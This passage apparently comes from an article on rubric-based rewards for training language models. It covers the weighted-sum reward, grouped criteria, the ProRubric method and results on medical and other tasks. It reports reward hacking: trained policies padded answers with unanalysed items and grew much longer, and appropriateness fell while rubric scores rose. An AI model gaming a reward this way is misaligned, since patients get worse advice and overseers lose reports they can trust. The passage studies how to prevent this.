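The researchers saw the incentive before training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. The grouped reward in the table uses the same criteria but gives points only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. ProRubric, their proposed method, also rewrites each group.

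| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by no more than that, while mentioning one more item raised it by 7.3 points.

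The grouped reward is

reward = (W₁g₁ + … + Wₘgₘ) / (W₁ + … + Wₘ),

where gₖ is 1 only if the response meets every criterion in group k, and Wₖ is the total weight of that group. In the medicine example, the warning and the doses could form one group, worth 1.7 points, and the side effects and the explanation of what each medicine treats another, worth 1.0.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
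| Warning and doses | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Everything except the warning | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Warning only | 0.37 | 0 |

Grouping gives different rewards to the two answers that had tied. It also makes giving the doses add more to the average reward when the policy is likely to give a warning. If the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to give the doses, independently of whether it gives a warning, the average reward under the weighted sum always rises by 0.026. Under grouping, the same change adds 0.013 if the policy gives a warning 20% of the time and 0.057 if it does so 90% of the time.

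But in the bottom row, an answer with only the warning now earns nothing, and an answer with everything except the warning beats it by more than before. The groups have to be chosen as carefully as the weights to match what people want. The annotator's CP-net avoids this problem because it ranks a warning as an improvement with or without the doses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar proposal by Lv and colleagues, who mark some criteria as prerequisites of others so that a response can't earn credit for a later step without the earlier one.

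ProRubric has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In clinical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, examining the problem and deciding what to do next. The model then rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. The judge gives one verdict per group.

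The next table shows the results for the smaller model. The grouped and single-score versions used the same training algorithm and the original criteria word for word.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
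| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Making answers shorter hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for a single score based on the whole list did as well as ProRubric. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that such scores worked better than weighted sums. A judge given the entire list can detect that an answer has missed the point, whatever else the answer contains.

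None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. Under ProRubric, the policy can still gain reward by completing one group instead of another, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Training the policy to imitate good responses, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to incomplete rubrics, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The results are consistent with both explanations. Regrouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which is good evidence that the weighted sum contributed. Incomplete rubrics may explain some of the remaining loss, since no original criterion penalized burying the advice. ProRubric's failure clauses address that omission, but removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3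 points.

The damage also depends on the task. With a weighted-sum reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models also compared whole answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. Adding relevant material earned extra points in writing too, and the researchers don't know why it did no harm there.
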